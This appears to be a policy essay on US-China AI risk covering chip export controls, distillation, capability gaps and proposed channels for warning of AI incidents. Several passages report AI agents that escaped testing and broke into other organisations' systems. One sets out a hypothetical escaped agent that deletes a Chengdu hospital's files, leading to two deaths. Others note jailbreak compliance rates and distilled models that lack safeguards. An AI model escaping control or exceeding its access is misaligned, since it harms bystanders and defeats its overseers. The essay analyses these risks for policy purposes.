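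Hirshleifer concluded that people contribute too little to ordinary public goods, and that the problem is milder with weakest-link goods and worse with best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in the laboratory and found the same pattern. This gives some hope for AI safety, though people playing for small sums do not worry that the other player may attack them.

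If each country carries a 2 percent risk, cutting the American risk to 1 percent reduces the joint risk by almost a full percentage point, whatever China does. In a true weakest-link problem, the United States would gain nothing by being safer than China. These risks behave more like ordinary pollution, and each country is similarly tempted to do too little. Suppose a disaster would cost each country 1,000, and a safety measure that costs 15 cuts the risk by one percentage point. The measure reduces each country's expected loss by 10. The combined benefit of 20 exceeds the cost, so the two countries should buy it together, but neither would buy it alone.

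A danger is a true weakest-link problem when it needs only one way out. If a terrorist group will search every country for a laboratory it can rob, its success depends largely on how secure the least secure laboratory is. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) call a good "weaker-link" when the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help. One of their examples is controlling computer viruses, and much of AI safety is probably a weaker-link good too.

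*Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, by Michael Brooks, an economist at the University of Tasmania, points out a flaw in the dyke example. An islander with a careless neighbour can stay dry by building another dyke across the middle of the island. But this costs more. If two people share a square island, protecting the whole coast takes four sides of dyke. If one of them walls off his own half, he needs three sides and his neighbour needs another two, for a total of five.

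A country can try to protect itself from AI disasters that begin abroad by building local defences. If American defences could stop 70 percent of the harm from Chinese AI disasters before it reached the United States, the 2 percent risk from China would fall to 0.6 percent. How far one country can protect itself therefore depends on how well its defences work against each danger.

### Pathogens, escaped agents and cyberattacks

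Engineered pathogens are among the hardest dangers to stop at a border. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared two decades earlier returned in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, a study of public goods, uses contagious disease as an example of a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection depends on whoever does the least.

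AI could make such an event more likely by helping someone with little training to design or grow a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, but if only American companies do this, the customer can order from a less careful supplier abroad. A country can also defend itself with vaccines and border closures. New Zealand kept COVID-19 largely out until late 2021, but it is a remote island country, and its isolation caused serious hardship.

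An escaped AI agent might also be beyond one country's reach. American engineers could block it from American networks and repair the flaws it exploited, but they could not switch off copies running in a Chinese data centre without China's help or an attack on the data centre. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 didn't establish copies abroad, so this danger remains a forecast.

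Ordinary cyberattacks are easier for a single country to defend against. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to about 150 countries, using an attack method leaked from the US National Security Agency. It disrupted British hospitals and Chinese petrol stations, and the United States later blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and computers that had it installed were safe. Each country could therefore have prevented most of the damage at home, even though none could have kept the leaked tool out.

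Other harms hardly cross borders. If a Chinese hospital's diagnostic software fails, Chinese patients suffer, and Chinese regulators can deal with it. But *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, quotes the Bletchley Declaration's statement that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suggests that domestic regulation might handle some risks, while weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and competitive pressure extend beyond any single country.

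### How American chip controls work

The United States tries to control AI abroad mainly through rules on chips, including chips made in other countries. Under its foreign direct product rules, a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American software or machinery can need an American licence before anyone ships it to China. Nearly all advanced chip factories depend on such tools.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the present system of export controls on 7 October 2022. It required licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced ones. BIS's stated aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage", and did not include preventing AI accidents.

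The first rules covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections to Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, roughly how much computing a chip does for its size. It also began requiring licences for shipments to more than 40 countries to stop buyers from rerouting chips to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep AI chips from sitting idle, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

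In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to ration advanced chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025). Close allies could buy chips almost freely, China could buy none, and dozens of countries in between, including India and Poland, faced national limits. The rule also introduced a control on the weights (trained parameters) of advanced models.

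In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept the older controls and warned that training AI models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres might support military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It later let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

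### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one abroad. In January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of the American cloud company Oracle. He also said that Malaysia had been building about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

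The new rule requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to computing above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

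The rule has several provisions meant to prevent evasion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that connected data centres count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the rule by splitting its work between buildings. A supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not tell it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the Chinese use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

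The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American-linked or pre-approved companies. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS will decide applications from data centres case by case, so the rule's effect depends partly on how many licences it grants.

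A Chinese company could still do useful work without a licence. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a Chinese-market version of the H100. About 750 such chips running continuously could do that much computing in five months. Today's leading models need far more, so the limit could hold back a company at the frontier but leave it enough computing to train a model that was impressive two years earlier.

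The rule also formally cancelled the Biden-era control on model weights, which the United States had never enforced. It thus tightened American control over the machines that train models while removing the control on the finished models. This makes sense if the aim is to slow China down, but less sense as a way to contain a dangerous AI capability, because a thief or careless employee can spread that capability by copying the weights.

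### How capability gets past the controls

Smugglers can send chips through a third country or a company that hides the real buyer. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. That range is too wide to show much about how well the controls work, except that some chips get past them.

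Congress is now investigating whether Nvidia overlooked such sales. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified for nearly 12 hours about Megaspeed, a former customer that the US government has reportedly considered blacklisting. He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The headline of Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, in Fortune, says Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips ended up in China. But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) quotes a congressman who was in the room as saying that Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted, without specifically saying they were Nvidia's. Huang maintains that his company has obeyed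 the law.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to thousands or millions of questions. It gets past chip controls more easily because no chip crosses a border, and it costs much less than discovering how to produce the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours strict chip controls, so its account, though specific, isn't neutral.

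To hinder distillation, developers can block suspicious accounts, limit how much a customer can ask and hide a model's intermediate reasoning, but each of these measures also inconveniences honest customers. A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original, but it may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, which can make it more dangerous than a faithful copy.

A rival can steal a whole model. A model with 670 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about 670 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief still needs chips to run it, but running one copy takes far fewer than training it did. Spies can also steal designs and know-how. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems for China's benefit.

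Companies in both countries publish open-weight models, which people abroad can download without smuggling or theft. An American criminal could use a Chinese model as easily as the Chinese military could use an American one, so each government has some reason to care about the other's rules on what developers may publish.

China is also replacing American chips with its own. *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that Huang blames the controls, arguing that restricting American suppliers helps companies such as Huawei develop competing technology and spread Chinese influence. Huang would profit from looser rules, but his argument is plausible, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from someone else. However, Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and controls on chipmaking tools make Huawei's chips harder to produce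 in large numbers. Selling China more chips might weaken Huawei, but it would also strengthen China's AI developers, at least for some years.

### How large the gap is

Three organisations have tried to measure the results, and they measured different things:

| Organisation | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | The best American and Chinese models on an index that combines many benchmarks | China 7 months behind on average since 2023, and between 4 and 14 months at different times |
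| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | The best closed and open-weight models, whatever their nationality | Open-weight models 4 to 8 months behind |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks | DeepSeek behind, most clearly in programming and cyber tasks |

Epoch AI, a research institute, measures how long Chinese developers take to match an American score. Its figure of seven months comes closest to measuring the gap between the two countries, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. The real gap is larger if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. The British figure is a better guide to how soon anyone can download abilities that now exist only behind a company's controls. All three measurements predate the newest models of late 2026.

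The American centre also tested how easily users could misuse the models. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and a different method might have given different figures. But if the result is roughly right, China's models could add more to the shared risk of misuse than American ones even if they are less capable.

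The gap in computing power is wider. In a 2025 Epoch AI dataset of AI supercomputers, machines in the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and machines in China had 15 percent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total and may have missed secret Chinese systems. Still, Chinese developers seem to have stayed within months of the frontier with much less computing power, which suggests that they use it efficiently, borrow heavily from American models, or both.

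None of these figures shows how much of the gap the controls have caused. American companies were ahead before October 2022, and they have more money. To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how far behind China would be without them.

### The case for acting alone

The best evidence that the controls work is a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, even if it trains one very good model. The controls still have some value when chips are smuggled, because smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support.

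Slowing a rival can also reduce danger directly. If fewer organisations can train frontier models, fewer can make a catastrophic mistake, and governments have fewer laboratories to watch. Some people support the controls for this reason, whatever they think about competition with China.

A lead also gives defenders time, though seven months helps more against some threats than others. If an American laboratory finds that its new model is very good at finding flaws in software, it can use the model to repair common programs before anyone can download a similar model. The WannaCry repair came only two months before the attack and protected everyone who had installed it. Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain gave the first doses of a fully tested vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast but still longer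 than a seven-month lead would have allowed.

Security helps regardless of what other countries do. Better protection of model weights makes a dangerous model less likely to reach a foreign army or a terrorist group. A country also benefits, whatever others do, from isolating AI agents during tests, watching for new diseases and keeping spare equipment for power grids. These measures are less likely than chip controls to provoke a rival, though a well-defended laboratory may worry a government that relies on spying for reassurance.

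Safety research can help even more widely, because it resembles a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to keep advanced AI under control, everyone can use it. Rendall and colleagues call this the flipside of the unilateralist's curse, in which one careless developer can cause a disaster for everyone.

Sharing safety research also has risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that advances in safety can also make AI more capable, and may help one country more than the other. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Some safety work also requires secret information. Estimating how badly AI could damage an electricity grid requires knowing the grid's weaknesses. A government could reasonably publish a method for detecting deception in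 AI models but keep its study of the grid secret.

### Whether a lead is spent on safety

Whether a lead helps depends largely on how AI could cause a disaster. If the first country to build superintelligence could prevent anyone else from building it, only the leader's precautions would matter. Slowing China while American developers worked carefully might then make everyone safer. But if many developers will run dangerous systems year after year, a lead only delays when the less careful ones catch up.

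Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes something close to the first case in his plan to use part of an American lead for safety work. He expected Washington to then negotiate an international safety system from a position of strength. But Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make control over advanced chips much less useful.

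The American companies that lead China also compete with one another. Chip controls may put OpenAI further ahead of DeepSeek, but they don't put it further ahead of Google or Anthropic. A developer that is seven months ahead of China and one month ahead of its nearest American competitor can lose its place in the market by pausing for two months. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the one-month gap would affect how careful the leader could be.

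The US government could require all American developers to pass the same tests before training or releasing a more powerful model. They could then all slow down without losing ground to one another, and the US lead over China would give them time to do so. But the Trump administration has argued against such regulation, and the chip export controls do not require anyone to use the lead for safety.

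### Whether the controls make joint work harder

Beijing objects when Washington tightens the controls. In June 2026, after an earlier change, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of repeatedly abusing export controls in the name of national security, according to *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 17 November, the day after BIS released its new rule, the ministry threatened countermeasures, according to the newspaper's *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" the same day.

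The protests did not stop the diplomacy. A day later Xi hugged Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of their talks promised more co-operation on AI. One economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thought Chinese officials attributed the new curbs to divisions within the American government, which gave them a reason to stay close to the president. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, also blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. Jervis found that governments usually see a rival as more united than it is. These readings are therefore mildly encouraging, because the Chinese government may be less alarmed by the curbs if it attributes them to confusion in Washington rather than to a plan.

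The damage to trust may be less visible than a cancelled meeting. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent also announced the plans to exchange AI testing methods with China. Chinese officials may therefore distrust a safety proposal from the Treasury. If American inspectors counted the chips in a Chinese data centre to confirm that nobody was training a dangerous model, the count would also help BIS find smuggled chips.

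Washington could reduce this problem by keeping safety talks separate from export controls. It could promise not to use information from the talks to enforce the controls, and avoid presenting chip restrictions as safety measures when their purpose is military advantage. Chinese officials might not believe the promise. Ending the controls wouldn't automatically create trust either, since China was suspicious of American intentions before the 2022 controls. It would also give up an advantage that Washington could use in negotiations.

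### China's controls

China's strongest controls are on minerals. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In October 2025 it announced rules requiring licences even for some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, similar to the American rules on foreign-made chips. Beijing suspended these measures after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce. The suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire in late November 2026.

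Traders can also get around these controls. After the 2024 ban, American imports of antimony compounds from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply, which suggests that traders were rerouting Chinese supplies. Each threat also gives the United States a reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China. Even a complete ban would not make any AI system safer, though it could slow the production of American chips and weapons or persuade Washington to relax its own controls.

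China's domestic rules are more relevant to safety. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and data, and to submit security assessments if their services could influence public opinion. The government can also order a Chinese company to withdraw a service without waiting for a court. This gives Beijing more direct power over its developers than Washington has over American ones. But much of the system exists to control what chatbots tell people about politics, and a model that gives approved political answers may still help someone attack a power grid.

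Beijing faces the same limit as Washington. If every Chinese laboratory became perfectly safe, China would still face the 2 percent risk from the United States in the original example. It could do little to reduce that risk, since American companies build most of the leading models and the 2026 break-ins by escaped agents came from an American company's tests. Chinese officials therefore have as much reason to worry about American safety rules as American officials do about Chinese ones.

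### Restraint by one side

A country could also stop building dangerous AI without waiting for an agreement. In the original example, the joint risk falls from 3.96 to 2 percent if the United States stops and China carries on. China's own risk would have to nearly double, from 2 to 3.96 percent, before the American pause made a disaster more likely. On this measure alone, stopping looks sensible, and the same calculation applies if China pauses instead.

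Governments reject the idea because they also fear being dominated, which the calculation leaves out. A seven-month lead would probably not last long if the leader stopped completely, but it might last more than seven months because Chinese developers learn from American models. If distillation explains much of China's progress, as the House chairmen allege, an American pause would leave Chinese companies with no newer American models to copy. People who make that allegation and also say that China would immediately overtake a paused America need to explain how.

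A Chinese pause might not slow American developers at all, because they learn less from Chinese developers than the reverse and would still have one another to compete with. But they would find it harder to cite China as a reason to avoid regulation.

Unilateral restraint sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded during the Cold War. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. By then the two governments trusted each other more, and both had reasons to get rid of the weapons anyway. Gorbachev was particularly worried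 about losing control of Soviet warheads as his country broke up.

When trust is low, limited restraint is easier to justify than broad restraint. An American developer could decline to publish the weights of a model that is unusually good at designing pathogens, or keep its AI agents off the internet until it can reliably confine them. Either step would lose it little ground to China and would protect the United States first. It would also reduce the danger to China, whether or not any Chinese developer did the same.

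## Warning channels and rules of conduct between rivals

A developer that keeps its AI agents off the internet makes an accident abroad less likely. If one happens anyway, the victim's government has to decide whether it is under attack, and the developer may be the only one who knows it isn't. A warning channel can carry an explanation of the accident to that government. Rules of conduct, such as a ban on aiming guns at the other side's ships, reduce the number of incidents that need explaining.

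### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and the two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about a channel for AI emergencies. They authorised further talks in Switzerland.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that both governments published accounts of the meeting but neither announced a concrete result. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American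 proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason to, since Washington was restricting China's supply of chips at the time. Many of Beijing's advisers also doubted that AGI was close, so losing control of it seemed a remote danger to them.

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times described this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House's wording was narrower and would still allow AI to analyse warning data or draft a leader's options, as long as a person made the final decision. Sullivan saw the understanding as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but the team did not seem particularly interested.

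### The revival in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos changed the administration's attitude. The model was so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had alarmed both governments, and that they had quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Daniel Remler, an American official who took part in the Geneva talks, said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

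On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had already said so (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*).

Diplomats had run the first round of AI talks. In 2026 the two countries' trade negotiators took over most of the co-ordination, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cited Reuters. The trade teams already met often, so they were a reliable way to get a message through. The analysis predicted that they would steer the talks towards trade matters such as export controls.

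On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua's account mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Leaving out chips avoided the argument that had derailed the Geneva talks.

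Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Both governments then announced that they would hold a regular AI dialogue and establish a channel for AI incidents.

The two sides seem to have agreed on little beyond the principle. A week later, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In mid-November the channel was not yet operating, and senior officials mostly contacted one another directly, according to sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

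Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). His support for guardrails was still a change, because he had argued that regulating AI would help China.

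Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi plans to come, according to the Russian news report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026).

### Comparing the two governments' accounts

The September announcements were almost identical. The November accounts differ much more:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
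|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel, September | The two countries will establish one for "SI incidents" | The two countries will establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
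| Human control, November | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should remain under human control, with no specific limits on military systems |

The September wording comes from the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Beijing's text does not use Trump's term, although the White House claimed that both sides had adopted it, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Since the White House applies the term to all AI, the two names should cover the same incidents.

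The claim that the two leaders agreed on human control of military AI rests on a television interview with Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cited a Xinhua report that Xi had called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which could refer to civilian AI as well as military systems. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems either.

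Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no major military operation should be launched without a human. The first version would require a person to take part whenever an autonomous boat chose a target. The second would let an admiral approve a patrol and then leave the boats to choose their own targets for hours. If two such fleets began returning each other's fire automatically, the fighting could spread within minutes without either government breaking the second version of the rule.

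Neither government has explained how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. A person would still be involved, as the agreement requires, but might have very little influence on the decision.

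Two of Bessent's other claims need confirmation from Beijing. He said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In the Axios interview that Brown reported, he said that China had come to take AI risks more seriously because it had underestimated its own open-weight models. His example was that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the US negotiator.

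Xi may well have said something close to what Bessent reported in November, since Beijing confirmed both the dialogue Bessent announced in May and the channel he proposed in September. But Bessent's account in an American television interview is not an order to Chinese commanders, and either government can easily reinterpret an unwritten promise later.

### Talks between the armed forces

The two armed forces have older channels of their own. Under a 1998 agreement, their officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They last met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

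Beijing also announced in September that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* called this the group's first meeting, while Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) called it the fourth.

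The memorandum was still unfinished in early December. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that China was keen to sign it but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. Experts it cited thought the existing arrangements suited collisions at sea or in the air but not a major crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China.

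An AI accident might not clearly belong to either set of talks between the two countries. The trade negotiators are building the AI channel, while the armed forces discuss ships and aircraft. If an escaped AI agent entered a military network, both groups would have grounds to handle it, and it is not clear which would contact the other country first.

### How a channel would handle a disabled hospital

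Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that can break into computers. The agent escapes, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and deletes files to make room for its own work. The hospital's systems fail and two patients die. Nobody in the US government knows about any of this.

In winter Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington. The case might unfold like this:

| Washington time | Event | Steps the September texts leave undefined |
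|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 p.m. | The agent enters the hospital's network | Whether entry alone requires a warning |
| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | The hospital's systems fail, and Chinese investigators find traffic from American servers | Whom Beijing can ask at that hour |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | The developer discovers the escape | Whether and how soon it must tell its government |
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | American officials decide to warn Beijing, where it is 3 a.m. | Which office makes contact, with whom, and what it discloses |
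| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | A Chinese official receives the warning | How to confirm that it is genuine, and what to do next |

This timetable is optimistic, since OpenAI needed nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Existing rules fall short of the domestic reporting duty that technology consultant Paul Triolo considers necessary. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But the report goes to the state's emergency office, not to the federal officials who would have to contact Beijing. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious cyber incident. Beijing could therefore learn of damage from an AI incident the same day, while Washington might not learn the cause for days. A reporting duty would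 have to cover suspected AI escapes as well as proven ones.

Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online system in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the Chengdu case, Beijing could receive a warning under Triolo's threshold while the agent was still exploring the network and the hospital had time to disconnect it, but under Chan's the warning would come after the deaths.

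A low threshold would produce many more warnings. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents in 2026. Officials who had to read about every intrusion into a public website might miss an intrusion into a hospital. The governments could collect minor cases in a weekly list and send urgent messages only about incidents involving hospitals, power grids, military networks or agents that nobody has managed to stop.

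So far, Bessent and He have mostly been the contacts between the two governments, but they cannot always be available. Triolo expects each country to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions. The American institution belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so Chinese officials may be reluctant to share much with it. If an incident affected a hospital, an engineer who can read server logs would be more useful than a president. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would involve the two leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear control systems or something similarly important.

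The warning should include the internet addresses the agent uses, the passwords it has stolen and instructions for removing it. The hospital doesn't need the model's parameters or details of its training. The hardest item to disclose is the software flaw that let the agent in. The hospital cannot protect itself properly without knowing about the flaw, but Chinese intelligence could use it against any American organisation that has not fixed it. American officials could tell the software's maker first and give Beijing instructions for blocking the attack while the maker prepares a repair.

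The Chinese official has to establish that the message really came from the US government. A telephone call is weak proof now that AI can imitate voices, so the two sides would need an encrypted line with codes agreed in advance and regular tests. The official also has to check whether the message is true. If the warning lists the times and addresses of the agent's connections, investigators in Chengdu can compare them with the hospital's records. A match would prove that the sender knows who ran the agent, but not that the attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would have the same list.

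Even a genuine warning is useless if it doesn't reach the people who need it. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried scientific instruments, and Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. In the Chengdu case, the warning has to reach the hospital, the investigators and whoever is drawing up options for retaliation. Beijing could also promise to acknowledge every message within an hour. Without an acknowledgement, American officials would not know whether Chinese leaders were responding to an accident or still believed they were under attack.

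### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The best-known warning channel grew out of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which Khrushchev proposed a settlement. By then, events could have made it out of date. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line, which began working that August.

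The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written messages by teleprinter. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other made its own translation. Writing gave leaders time to think and removed the risk that an interpreter would make a mistake in the middle of an argument. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour so they would discover a broken line before leaders needed it in a crisis.

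On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. American aircraft carriers launched planes towards the ship, and Soviet forces in the area could have taken them for an attack on Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

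This is close to what an AI channel would have to do. One government had to explain an act that could look hostile, and it succeeded because its message was early and specific, and Soviet forces could watch what the planes did next. An escaped agent is harder to explain, since the American president might not know about it in time and Chinese officials cannot observe its intentions as Soviet forces could observe the planes.

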